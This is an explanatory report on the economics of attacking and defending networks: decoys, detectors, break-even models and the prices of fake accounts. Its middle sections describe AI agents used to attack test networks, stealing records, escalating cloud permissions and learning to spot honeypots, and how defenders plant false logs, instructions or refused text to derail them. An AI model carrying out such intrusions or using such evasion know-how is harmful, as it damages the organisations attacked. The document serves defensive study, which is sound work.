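Evron's notes estimate the attacker's computing bill at $100,000 and advise companies to budget for AI use during an incident. METR's six-day investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits. METR was studying the agents' reasoning, so this doesn't measure what Hugging Face spent, but it suggests that investigating a large automated attack can cost as much as carrying it out. People at the talk also thought decoys would have helped, since harmless activity rarely touches them, so their alarms are much more likely to be real.

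## Do decoys make attackers pay?

A decoy is a fake machine, file or credential planted to mislead intruders and reveal them. Security engineers call a fake machine a honeypot, and a fake file or password a honeytoken or canary. For example, a company might leave the password to a non-existent database in a shared folder and wait for somebody to try it. The detectors described so far depend on judging whether an activity looks normal, which is unnecessary with a decoy because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one.

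### What a decoy costs an intruder

Decoys hurt attackers mainly by exposing them. Suppose a tenth of the machines on a large network are decoys, and an intruder who can't tell them from real ones tries machines at random. The chance of avoiding every decoy after n machines is about 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. If half the machines are decoys, the chance is 3% after five.

Decoys also waste an intruder's time. If a share d of the targets are decoys, the intruder has to try 1/(1 − d) targets on average to reach each real one. Making half the targets decoys doubles the work, while making a tenth of them decoys adds only 11%. The waste is greater if the decoys look more tempting than the real machines or if the intruder takes longer to give up on them.

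Just suspecting that there are decoys can slow an intruder down. An intruder who expects them has to check each target first or avoid any that look too easy, including some real ones.

### Why decoys raise few false alarms

In the earlier example, a detector that flagged 0.1% of 100,000 harmless events a day raised about 100 false alarms for each real attack. Suppose that harmless activity touches a decoy once a week, and the one real attack each day always touches one. About 88% of the decoy alarms would then be real. If half of the attacks touched a decoy, about 78% would still be real.

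Harmless contact with decoys happens, for example, when an employee explores an unfamiliar folder or a maintenance program scans the whole network. AI assistants may make it more common. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key to a set of records but used a planted key it found instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block in this experiment.

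### Tests on professional intruders

Organisations hire security professionals, known as red teams, to attack their networks and find weaknesses. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes an exercise in which the same three-person red team attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, 19% of the machines were decoys, but the team didn't know this. It aimed 83% of its exploits at the decoys, so the average decoy drew about 21 times as many exploits as the average real machine. The team had chosen the machines that looked most vulnerable, and when its exploits failed, it blamed its typing or its tools.

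Before the second attack, the researchers told the team about the decoys. The team switched from targeting Windows XP machines to targeting Windows 7 machines, although both kinds included real machines and decoys. For the third attack, the researchers said there were decoys when there were none. The team spent a lot of time looking for them, confidently labelled some real machines as fake, and never concluded that the network had no decoys.

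For the fourth attack, the team received the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. The team could then avoid detection, but only by using slower, older methods and sending no traffic across the network.

A study of three people who learned from each round, with no comparison group, can't show how large these effects usually are. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses a much larger experiment, the Tularosa Study, in which 123 professionals each spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For 60 of them, the network also had 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines, but every exploit against them failed. Some participants read a warning that there might be deception on the network.

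The last column of the table counts alarms from attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit, on real machines.

| Decoys | Warning | Participants | Successful exploits reported (average) | EternalBlue alarms (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No | Yes | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Participants who faced decoys reported far fewer successes, and those who also read the warning made the least progress. Thirteen participants without decoys copied valuable files, compared with six who faced decoys. This difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Decoys, when present, received 35% of the network packets and 52% of the commands that named a particular address.

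Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a break-in on a real machine. But the alarms were easy to set off, because half the machines were decoys and a single packet to one of them was enough. An ordinary scan of the network would have triggered an alarm, though a careful intruder might not scan so widely.

The warning made people easier to detect. Warned participants set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned participants, apparently because they went looking for the deception. They also aimed their main attack tool at twice as many decoys, though only half as many of them tried to log in to a decoy.

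Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," the participant wrote. Warning participants without deploying any decoys had no statistically significant effect, although some people in that group blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there.

No defenders responded to the alarms, so participants risked nothing by setting them off. They also had only one day for a job that more than half said usually takes them a week or longer. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues compared the groups on many measures but reported only the significant differences, so some of these may be due to chance. But a second experiment, the Moonraker Study, supports these findings. According to Ferguson-Walter, fewer participants completed their task when there was deception, and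 they spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as to real machines.

### Do AI attackers take the bait?

AI agents seem to fall for decoys more often than people do. *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026), from the security company Horizon3.ai, compares 21 models with 47 human testers from an earlier study. The models looked at 174 items, such as file listings and web traffic, and marked what they would attack. They fell for traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for people. When a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it still marked it for attack 73% of the time.

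However, the test didn't penalise the models for marking a line, so they had little reason to be cautious. It shows what attracts a model better than it shows how an agent behaves when one mistake could end the attack.

The traps distracted people, who marked 22% fewer real weaknesses when traps were present, but the models showed no significant drop. The models were also better than people at finding real weaknesses, with 77.6% correct compared with 44%. A decoy may therefore be useful mainly as an alarm against an AI agent that can follow every lead at once.

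An agent that finds an easier route may not touch a decoy. In two trial runs by Ghifiardi, a small language model found a real key that the server was leaking, ignored the decoys and exported the protected records within six requests. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model to separate the effect of a decoy from the effect of fixing the leak.

| Setup | Successful thefts | Attacker identified and blocked |
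|---|---|---|
| Leak open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fake key in place of the leak | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak alone prevented every theft. The fake key prevented no further thefts, but it revealed the attacker because it was exactly where the attacker would look. Comparing only the first and third setups would make the decoy seem responsible for the whole improvement.

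### Keeping an agent busy

A decoy wastes an AI attacker's time only as long as it remains convincing. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) tested decoys run by language models. Each model received the technical description of a web application and made up a plausible reply to every request. AI attackers sent these decoys an average of 78.5 requests, against 30.7 for decoys that followed fixed rules. The attackers recognised the model-run decoys 24% of the time and the fixed-rule decoys far more often.

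On average, computing for the attackers cost 3.5 times as much as for the decoys, but the cheapest attacker cost less to run than some of the decoys it faced. Slow replies sometimes revealed the decoys, because even the fastest of the main models typically took more than three seconds to answer.

When Vero and colleagues told the decoys to persuade attackers that the application couldn't be hacked, the average rose to 101.9 requests, but attackers recognised the decoys 45% of the time. Decoys that tried to slip instructions to the attacking agent did worse, averaging 49.1 requests and being recognised 50% of the time.

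Defenders can also plant misleading text on real machines. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques for this. For example, defenders can falsely record in a log that an update has fixed all known flaws, or create a loop of files that each refer to the next. In one test, the AI agent always followed a chain of 250 nested folders with enticing names to the end.

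The researchers tested the techniques on an agent that used GPT-4o, a model that is well out of date. The agent attacked each of 11 practice machines three times with ten planted texts and three times without them. It managed the initial break-in in 14 of 33 runs without the texts and in none with them. The paper reports that the defence protected all 11 machines, but the agent never broke into four of them even without the texts.

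### Tracebit's two studies

The most detailed figures on how much decoys hinder AI attackers come from Tracebit, a company that sells decoys and so has an interest in the results. In its tests, an AI agent starts with few permissions in an Amazon cloud account with deliberate weaknesses, and tries to gain more permissions, run code or reach protected data. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in an early test, the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and decoys gave the defender about eight minutes' warning.

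Eight minutes leaves defenders little time to respond, so Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (July 2026) looks at whether a decoy can also stop the attack. The decoy is a stored secret containing text on a sensitive subject that the attacker's model, or the company that runs it, refuses to handle. An agent often stops working after reading the text.

In 152 runs with five models, the share of runs ending in complete compromise fell from 36% to 1%. Tracebit counts a compromise as complete if the agent gains full control of the account and a lasting way back in. The share of runs in which the agent completed at least one of ten possible attacks fell from 91% to 15%.

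The comparison runs had no decoys, so the study can't separate the effect of the text from that of an ordinary decoy. Tracebit also dropped runs that failed for reasons it considered unrelated, such as an unavailable model. More seriously, the method depends on the safeguards of the attacker's model or its provider, and Tracebit had not tested models with the safeguards removed.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) covers 773 runs with seven models and nine techniques. Most of the techniques waste the agent's effort or steer it away from real targets. This time, the comparison runs contained ordinary decoys. With all nine techniques in place, the attacker's spending per objective, such as reading protected data, rose from $1.33 to $31.10.

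That is a 23-fold increase, but it doesn't mean that attacks cost 23 times as much to run. Spending per objective is

spending per run / objectives per run

Objectives achieved per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23, a factor of 10.8, which alone would have raised the cost per objective to about $14. Higher spending per run accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.2. This split is approximate because the spending figures cover six models and the objective counts cover seven. Spending per run rose between 1.6 and 3.9 times for individual models. If the agents had still succeeded as often as before, that increase would have raised the cost per objective to only about $2 to $5.

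Successes fell more for some models than for others. Four of the models reached an objective in 39 of 40 comparison runs and in none of the 40 runs with all nine techniques. The other three succeeded in every comparison run. With all nine techniques, GLM succeeded in two of ten runs, Claude Opus in three, and OpenAI's Astra in eight.

Astra, the model that coped best, took an average of 81 minutes per run instead of nine and spent $21.77 instead of $5.55, while completing 1.1 objectives per run instead of 2.4. The extra spending raised its cost per objective more than the lost successes did, but an objective still cost only about $20.

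Most of the effect on the four weaker models came from a false security report that Tracebit planted, which described the real targets as decoys. The report alone cut the models' successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents believed it and stopped early. The false warning to the red team had worked in much the same way.

Another technique drew agents into cracking encrypted material in stages. It raised GLM's average time to reach a first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but GLM still reached one in all ten runs. The delay is useful only if somebody acts on the alarm in that time.

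Each combination of model and technique had only about ten runs. Astra's eight successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 49% and 94%. Tracebit excluded refusals, blocks by the model's provider and technical failures, so it did not count them as successes for the defence. The two-hour limit may have made the decoys look more effective than they were, since a delayed agent might have succeeded with more time.

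### Can attackers learn to avoid decoys?

Attackers can learn to recognise at least the common kinds of decoy. *Rouxii* (2026) compares AI attackers that differ only in whether their instructions prepare them for honeypots. Prepared attackers identified 97% of the honeypots, while unprepared ones identified 19%. The prepared attackers mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time, so their caution hardly hindered them. The study also found that attackers can use some honeypots against their owners, for example by making them report false information.

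These results also suggest that the models Prinos and colleagues tested may have attacked traps they recognised partly because nobody had told them to avoid traps.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that an attacking agent works less well when it is suspicious of the data it reads, and their tests support this. They tried several ways of protecting such an agent against their planted texts. The most balanced one reduced the texts' success rate from 84% to 14%, but it also made the agent reject 25% of harmless data. Stricter instructions reduced the rate to about 1%, but the agent then rejected 94% of harmless data and could hardly attack anything.

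They calculate that even if each text had a 14% chance of fooling the agent, ten texts would have a 78% chance of fooling it at least once. This assumes the agent's mistakes are independent, but an agent that sees through one false log entry will probably see through similar ones.

The two studies probably disagree about how much attackers lose by being cautious because they used different decoys. The attackers in *Rouxii* looked for signs of particular honeypots, while a false sentence in a log has no such signs. Defenders can also make decoys less predictable. For example, *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a honeypot that changes its replies based on what the agent has already done.

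Developers may also train models on the published tricks. Tracebit expects this soon and has already found more capable models harder to deceive. Planted instructions are likely to stop working first. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, and Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that phrasing their texts as instructions usually made the texts less effective.

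False information should stay effective for longer, because an agent in an unfamiliar network has to act on information it can't check. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of their texts, the texts' success rate fell to 11%, but the agent also rejected 49% of harmless data. A newer model might reject less harmless data. Astra succeeded eight times in ten, and Tracebit doesn't mention any special training.

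### Attackers with plenty of time and money

Paying $31 instead of $1.33 won't deter anyone who expects to earn thousands from stolen data. Tracebit concedes that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run several attempts at once. Claude Opus succeeded in 30% of attempts with all nine techniques in place. At that rate, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

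Each of those attempts can also set off alarms, even if the attacker has a large budget. Detection hurts the attacker only if the defender responds, and the response must be quick against an agent that needs just a few minutes. In a test by Ghifiardi, an attacker who already had a valid key logged in to a decoy, and the system was refusing the key within 303 milliseconds. Meanwhile, a legitimate user completed all 100 requests. This was a single measurement in a small laboratory setup. An attacker with several stolen identities could also continue under another one, so the attacker's loss again depends on the price of an identity.

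### The work of keeping decoys believable

Ferguson-Walter writes that elaborate honeypots are too expensive for many networks because keeping them safe, realistic, interesting and up to date takes a lot of work. She instead recommends simple fake machines and planted data, which are cheap to set up. The Tularosa Study used decoys of this kind, and they fooled all but one participant.

Planted text costs even less to run. Tracebit points out that its traps use no computing time when an agent reads them, while the agent uses some for every step it takes in response. But Tracebit also expects to keep testing and changing its traps as models improve, and a defender has to pay for that work even in years when nobody attacks. Simple decoys need some upkeep too, since a fake Windows XP machine stands out once the defender has replaced all the real ones.

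## When is an attack no longer worth its cost?

Raising the cost of achieving an objective from $1.33 to $31 stops only attackers who value the objective at less than $31. Economists predict who will stop by comparing the cost of an attack with what it earns and how often it works.

### The break-even condition

Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds, G the attacker's gain if it does, L what the attacker loses if it fails, and c the cost of trying. The attack pays on average when

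pG − (1 − p)L > c

which is the same as

p > (c + L) / (G + L)

Suppose a thief wants a $1,000 laptop, spends $20 on a disguise and loses a $100 card if the bank refuses the payment. To profit on average, the thief has to succeed more than 10.9% of the time. If the card cost only $10, the threshold would be about 3%. When trying costs nothing, the condition gives the deterrent inspection rate from the hospital example.

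The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In the essay *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. The cost c therefore includes what the attacker could have gained from paid work or another attack.

Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of punishment affects the number of offences more than its severity does. One possible reason, based on the condition above, is that a harsher penalty raises only L, while stopping more attacks makes the attacker lose L more often and collect G less often.

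### Cost to break

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a weakness in it. This expresses the older idea of a work factor in money. By this measure, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

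A company can estimate its product's cost to break by offering rewards. If it pays $5,000 for every new weakness and fixes each one until the reports stop, the cost to break is probably at least $5,000. If somebody sells it a weakness in a rival's product for $2,000, the rival's cost to break is at most $2,000. With a learned detector, the reports may never stop, because nobody knows how to remove all its blind spots. In that case, the company learns only how cheaply people can find new blind spots.

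Thieves usually do reuse a method, so Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, calculated what a reusable one is worth. Their thief robs one victim after another until a theft exposes the method and the defenders fix the weakness. If each theft has a chance e of exposing it, the thief can expect 1/e thefts. With a chance q of conviction and a punishment equivalent to a fine F, the method is worth

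(pG − qF) / e

For example, a thief might have a 50% chance of stealing $10,000 each time, and a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to $100,000. Each theft is then worth $4,000 on average. If 2% of thefts expose the method, the thief can use it 50 times on average, so the method is worth $200,000. If 4% do, it is worth $100,000. A system that costs $150,000 to break would therefore deter this thief if the exposure rate were 4%, but not if it were 2%. For a learned detector, exposure means somebody reports the disguise and the operator retrains the detector to recognise it.

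Faster repairs don't help against a thief who automates the attack and robs everyone at once. Schechter and Smith assume that each additional target increases the thief's risk of losing all the loot. If every target holds the same amount and adds 0.1 percentage points to that risk, the thief does best by attacking about 500 targets, or about 250 if each adds 0.2 points. The added risk is very small when all the targets use the same packaged defence, since an attack that gets past one will probably get past the others.

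### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

The same extra cost can make one attack no longer worthwhile and hardly affect another. The table compares a fraudster who sends the same message to a million people with one who spends weeks preparing to deceive a single finance department. For simplicity, we assume that a failed attack loses each fraudster only what they spent on it.

| | Mass attack | Targeted attack |
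|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | $0.02 | $5,000 |
| Chance of success | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Gain from a success | $500 | $200,000 |
| Expected profit per target | $0.03 | $15,000 |
| Profit if each target costs $1 more | −$0.97 | $14,999 |
| Profit if the chance of success halves | $0.005 | $5,000 |

An extra dollar per target would turn the mass attacker's $30,000 profit into a $970,000 loss but barely affect the targeted attacker. Charges for accounts, queries or computing time therefore work mainly against mass attacks. Halving the chance of success hurts both attackers. Each failure would have to cost the targeted attacker about $16,700 to deter them through losses alone.

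Real mass attacks can have even thinner margins. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) cites a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800, or 0.0008 cents per email. If the spammer just broke even, the campaign also cost about $2,800, which would pay for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of only 386 victims.

In one experiment that Herley cites, 72% of people fell for personalised messages, compared with 16% for generic ones. But if personalising spam made it 4.5 times as successful, each email would earn only 0.0028 cents more, so personalising would be profitable only if it cost less than that per email. An attacker who works on each victim separately therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average, and a way to identify them.

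Language models reduce the cost of finding a software weakness and writing a program to exploit it. The blog post *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, describes a 2025 economic model by Carlini and colleagues in which an attacker's net gain is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus that cost. At $10 per victim, an attack that costs $50,000 needs more than 5,000 victims to pay off. If the cost falls to $500, just over 50 victims are enough, so programs with few users also become worth attacking.

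### Why many possible attacks never happen

Most people ignore much of the security advice they receive, yet most of them escape harm in any given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by the attacker's average return. When an attack targets the whole population, the money from its successes has to cover the cost of its failures, so it can be unprofitable even if some people are very easy to rob.

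Their example is a bank customer who uses their dog's name as a password and has $100 in the account. Suppose 1% of customers do this, and software can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account per million people tried, which is worth a hundredth of a cent per person. If 100 attackers use the same trick and share the money, each gets a hundredth of that. The customer is safe because too few others make the same mistake for the attack to be worthwhile.

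An attacker who could pick out the careless customers in advance would avoid this problem. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that attackers then have the same trouble with false alarms as defenders. In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker must find signs 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Attackers can also struggle to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need helpers to pass the money on, and each helper is useful only once or twice.

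This protection weakens as software becomes able to find out more about people. If software could find the dog's name for half of all customers and the username for half, instead of 1% in each case, the trick would open one account for every 400 people tried. Ignoring competition and the bank's own fraud checks, that would be worth 25 cents per person tried, about 2,500 times as much as before.

### When a detector deters

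A detector can change the attacker's calculation even when it misses many attacks. According to *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005), a firm benefits from an intrusion detector only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value. Below that value, the detector can leave the firm worse off than if it had none.

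For example, in a small inspection game, an employee can earn $600 by selling a customer's file but loses $400 if the firm inspects and finds out. The firm therefore has to inspect 60% of sales to deter the employee. An inspection costs $20 and, if timely, prevents $1,000 of the $1,500 damage from a sale, so inspecting is worthwhile when the chance of a sale is at least 2%. The table shows the Nash equilibrium results for each time an employee opens a file.

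| | Sales that raise an alarm | Harmless occasions that raise one | Files sold | Firm's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | – | 2.0% | $30.00 |
| High threshold | 40% | 1% | 3.3% | $36.30 |
| Low threshold | 80% | 5% | 0.13% | $1.90 |

With the low threshold, the firm can deter employees by inspecting three quarters of the alarms. Each alarm is strong enough evidence to justify an inspection even when sales are very rare. The detector saves about $28 per occasion, so it pays for itself if it costs less than that to buy and run.

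With the high threshold, inspecting every alarm would catch only 40% of sales, which is below the critical 60%. To reach 60%, the firm also has to inspect some occasions that raised no alarm. These are less suspicious than they would be without a detector, so the firm inspects them only once more employees are selling files. As a result, the setting with the fewest false alarms leads to more sales than having no detector. As with the hospital, the firm could avoid this by committing to an inspection rate in advance.

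Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared this game-theoretic approach with decision theory, which takes the probability of an attack as given. They found that decision theory often makes the detector too strict or too lenient, and that game theory usually costs the firm less. But game theory requires estimates of what attackers gain and lose, which are harder to get than estimates of how often attacks occur. When both methods give nearly the same settings, decision theory costs the same or less.

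### Moving to another route

If one route into a network becomes more costly to attack, the attacker may switch to another. Varshney and Wu (2026) model this for future mobile networks in *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture*. The defender chooses how to divide the network into parts and where to put protection. The attacker sees these choices, then picks a route to a target and how much effort to spend.

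A route's yield is the value of its target multiplied by the chance of getting through each step undetected. In the main version of the model, the attacker's cost rises with the square of their effort. The attacker therefore puts in effort in proportion to the yield, and the expected damage is proportional to the yield squared.

For example, suppose one route leads to a target worth 18 with a 20% chance of getting through, and another leads to a target worth 12 with a 25% chance. Their yields are 3.6 and 3.0, so the attacker takes the first route and does damage of 3.6² = 12.96. If the defender halves that route's yield to 1.8, the attacker switches to the second route and does damage of 9, rather than the 3.24 that would result if there were no other way in. Lowering the first yield only to 3.0 would have achieved as much, so the rest of the money would have been better spent on the second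 route. In the simulated network, the best defence left several routes equally attractive.

An AI monitor can give attackers a new way in. If a monitor makes a route 1.5 times as easy to get through but detects 40% of the attacks on it, the yield falls to 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times its former value. If it detects only 30%, the yield rises to 1.05 times that value. Dividing the simulated network into six parts without any protection increased the damage from 12.53 to 16.46. With the best protection for each design, the damage was 0.90 in the divided network and 2.10 in the undivided one.

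In Varshney and Wu's model, four of the ten hypothetical attackers could make a profit against weak detectors, and none could against strong ones. The advantage of a newly invented route over the existing ones rose from 0.82 with weak detectors to 1.12 with strong ones. They conclude that better defences give the most capable attackers more reason to look for new routes. However, the new route earns no more than it did before, so attackers still do better to stay away if finding it would cost more than it earns. The values in the model are illustrative and do not come from recorded attacks.

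### Moving to another victim

Attackers can also switch victims. Florêncio and Herley mention a technique that made shop terminals accept a stolen European bank card without the right PIN. Thieves had little reason to use it, because the same shops also accepted American cards that needed no PIN.

Schechter and Smith write that a potential victim has two aims, to make attacks less profitable and to be the last target a thief would choose. The second aim can conflict with the interests of other victims. For example, a thief might expect a profit of $10,000 from robbing one company and $9,000 from robbing its neighbour. The first company would lose $30,000 in a robbery, so it spends $5,000 on protection that cuts the thief's profit there to $8,000. The thief instead robs the neighbour, which loses $50,000. The first company is $25,000 better off, but the two companies together lose $55,000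 instead of $30,000.

The thief gains less by moving to the neighbour, which was the second choice. If preparing a robbery costs another $9,500, only the first company was worth robbing to begin with. Protecting that company then makes the thief give up, and the neighbour is no worse off.

Sharing information about attacks helps other victims more reliably, because it raises the chance e that each theft exposes the method. It can also help the company that shares, since a thief who wants to keep using a method will avoid companies known for reporting. Schechter and Smith cite a study which found that burglars were less likely to rob homes with signs that the residents would report it.

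### Who pays for protection

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect itself. One version of their reasoning assumes that every extra dollar reduces the remaining risk by the same proportion. If a firm expects to lose E without protection and spends z, its total cost is

E·e^(−kz) + z

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and k measures how well the spending works. The total is lowest at z = ln(kE)/k, provided kE is above 1. As a share of E, this is ln(kE)/(kE), which can never exceed 1/e, or about 37%. A firm that expects to lose $100,000 and can halve the remaining loss with each $10,000 should spend about $27,900 and accept an expected loss of about $14,400.

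The 37% limit depends on how quickly the benefits of spending diminish. The calculation also leaves out attackers who switch to another route, and counts only the firm's own losses. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Ross Anderson, 2001) argued that security often fails because the people who could protect a system don't bear the loss when it fails. Its best-known example is cash machine fraud. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show the customer was wrong, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. British banks became careless and suffered a wave of fraud, although they spent more on security than American banks.

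The same problem arises when attackers use one company's systems to harm others. An email provider may lose little when spammers open accounts on its service, so it has little reason to pay for checks that would make those accounts expensive. Making the provider liable for some of the harm would give it a reason, but could also lead it to turn away honest customers.

### Attackers the theory fits badly

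The break-even condition works best for people who attack for money and make many attempts. Florêncio and Herley explicitly leave out attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and those who want one particular victim. A state's intelligence service may value a single document at far more than anyone else would pay for it, so the defender can't estimate G from market prices. Its staff may also face no punishment if they fail. Higher costs can still limit how many operations its budget covers.

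Attackers who want to do damage gain from the victim's loss itself. Schechter and Smith put terrorists in this group, along with competitors, who can profit from a rival's losses without stealing anything. Backups and reversible payments reduce what a thief can earn, but they deter a saboteur only if they also reduce the damage.

An attacker of this kind may also wait. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025) models an attacker who gains the difference between what others could have achieved by cooperating and what they actually achieve. If that difference is growing, the attacker may do best to keep the system fragile and bring it down later. A defender who sees no attacks could then wrongly conclude that the costs are high enough to deter them.

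Other attackers misjudge their chances. If the targeted fraudster in the earlier table succeeds once in 100 attempts, each attempt loses $3,000 on average. A fraudster who believes the chance is one in ten will still try, and at $5,000 an attempt may run out of money before discovering the mistake. A successful attack harms its victims just as much whether or not the attacker profits overall.

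## What do attackers really pay, and has raising the price worked?

A fraudster who overestimates the odds of success may keep paying for failed attempts, but attackers who target many victims seem to avoid spending until they have to. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) tested this idea in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, using attacks that the antivirus company Symantec had detected on more than a million computers.

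### Attackers keep tools that still work

In their model, an exploit costs a lot to build and almost nothing to keep using. It earns less over time as machine owners update their software, and the attacker replaces it only when a new one would earn enough extra to cover its cost. Suppose a new exploit costs $10,000 to build and each additional machine is worth 50 cents. If it works on 50,000 machines that the old exploit can't reach, it earns an extra $25,000 and is worth building. If it works only on the same machines as the old one, it earns nothing extra.

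The model therefore predicts that mass attackers use one exploit for each version of a program and replace it slowly. The researchers had 2.3 million observations, each describing a pair of attacks on similar computers. When less than about 800 days separated the two attacks, the second usually exploited the same weakness as the first. At 1,000 days, it still did in about 20% of pairs. Attackers did use two exploits against Internet Explorer 7, but the second was almost a copy of the first with the variables renamed, so it took almost no work to build. The results were less clear for server software.

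Symantec could record only the attacks it recognised, so its data omits new exploits that got past its software and probably overstates how long attackers keep their tools. Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge that exploits may change slowly because few people can write them, rather than because attackers avoid the effort. Either way, attackers would replace exploits faster if programming became easier, and the researchers collected their data in 2013, long before AI could write exploits.

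When a defender makes a tool useless, the attacker has to pay for a new one. But attackers have no reason to use a better tool while a crude one still works, so a defender who sees only crude attacks can't conclude that better ones would fail.

### Paying people to solve puzzles

Attackers can often buy a way past a defence. Websites use CAPTCHAs, tests that usually show a picture of distorted letters, to stop software from opening accounts in bulk. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied companies that solve these tests for a fee, both by hiring them and by signing up as their workers.

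Websites had largely beaten CAPTCHA-solving software because they could change their puzzles faster than programmers could write new solvers. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a $10,000 solver with 30% accuracy would have to attempt more than 65 million puzzles before it became cheaper than human labour. After a programmer published a solver for one popular puzzle service in December 2009, the service changed its puzzles within about six weeks.

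Attackers hired people instead. Workers' pay for solving 1,000 puzzles fell from as much as $10 in 2007 to between 50 and 75 cents in 2010, as employers moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Customers paid $1 to $20 per 1,000. In a test lasting about five months, seven of eight services gave the right answer 86% to 90% of the time, and the median reply took 14 seconds.

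At $1 per 1,000, each solution costs 0.1 cents. The spam campaign that Herley describes earned 0.0008 cents per email, so requiring a puzzle for every email would have made it unprofitable. Requiring a puzzle only to open an account would have made little difference, because a spammer could recover the cost by sending about 125 emails from that account.

### What happened when Google tightened its phone checks

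Many services now require users to enter a code sent to a phone number before they can open an account. In *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014) bought 4,695 Google accounts that had passed this check. Merchants charged $85 to $500 per 1,000 accounts, compared with $5 to $8 for the same number at two email providers without a phone check. Google disabled 68% of the first batch they bought within a month, so each surviving account cost about three times the listed price.

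During the study, the price fell by 30% to 40%, apparently because merchants had found nearly free phone numbers. According to the slides by Thomas and colleagues, a merchant solved one CAPTCHA to get an internet phone number, then used it to claim five forwarding numbers. Each forwarding number could verify five Google accounts, so one CAPTCHA was enough for 25 accounts.

In January, Google blocked the numbers that merchants obtained this way. It also limited other known internet numbers, and some Indian and Indonesian ones, to verifying one account each. The price returned to its earlier level. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, only 12% came from the phone carrier behind 80% of the first batch. Some merchants were using internet phone services the researchers had not seen before.

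The crackdown restored the price and closed the cheapest route, but merchants found new suppliers within three months. Thomas and colleagues tracked prices but not the total number of accounts sold, so their results don't show whether abuse fell.

### What a fake account costs now

Sellers have since made the purchase simpler. Trend Micro, a security company, describes services that sell only the code, so the buyer doesn't have to manage a phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) presents an index that tracks these prices daily for more than 500 platforms in every country. The table compares the index's average prices from July 2024 to July 2025 with the older prices.

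| What the attacker buys | Period | Price per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved CAPTCHAs | 2009–10 | $1–$20 |
| Google accounts with a phone check | Study published in 2014 | $85–$500 |
| Phone checks, Russia | 2024–25 | $80 |
| Phone checks, UK | 2024–25 | $100 |
| Phone checks, US | 2024–25 | $260 |
| Phone checks, Australia | 2024–25 | $3,240 |
| Phone checks, Japan | 2024–25 | $4,930 |

The products differ, since a phone check is only one part of a finished account, but a decade of tighter checks has not made these products expensive in most of these countries. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Jerusalem Post.

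Listed prices can also mislead. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. A buyer who has to pay for failures would spend almost five times the first seller's listed price for each verified account. Much of the difference in success rates came from using real SIM cards instead of virtual numbers, which platforms can recognise more easily.

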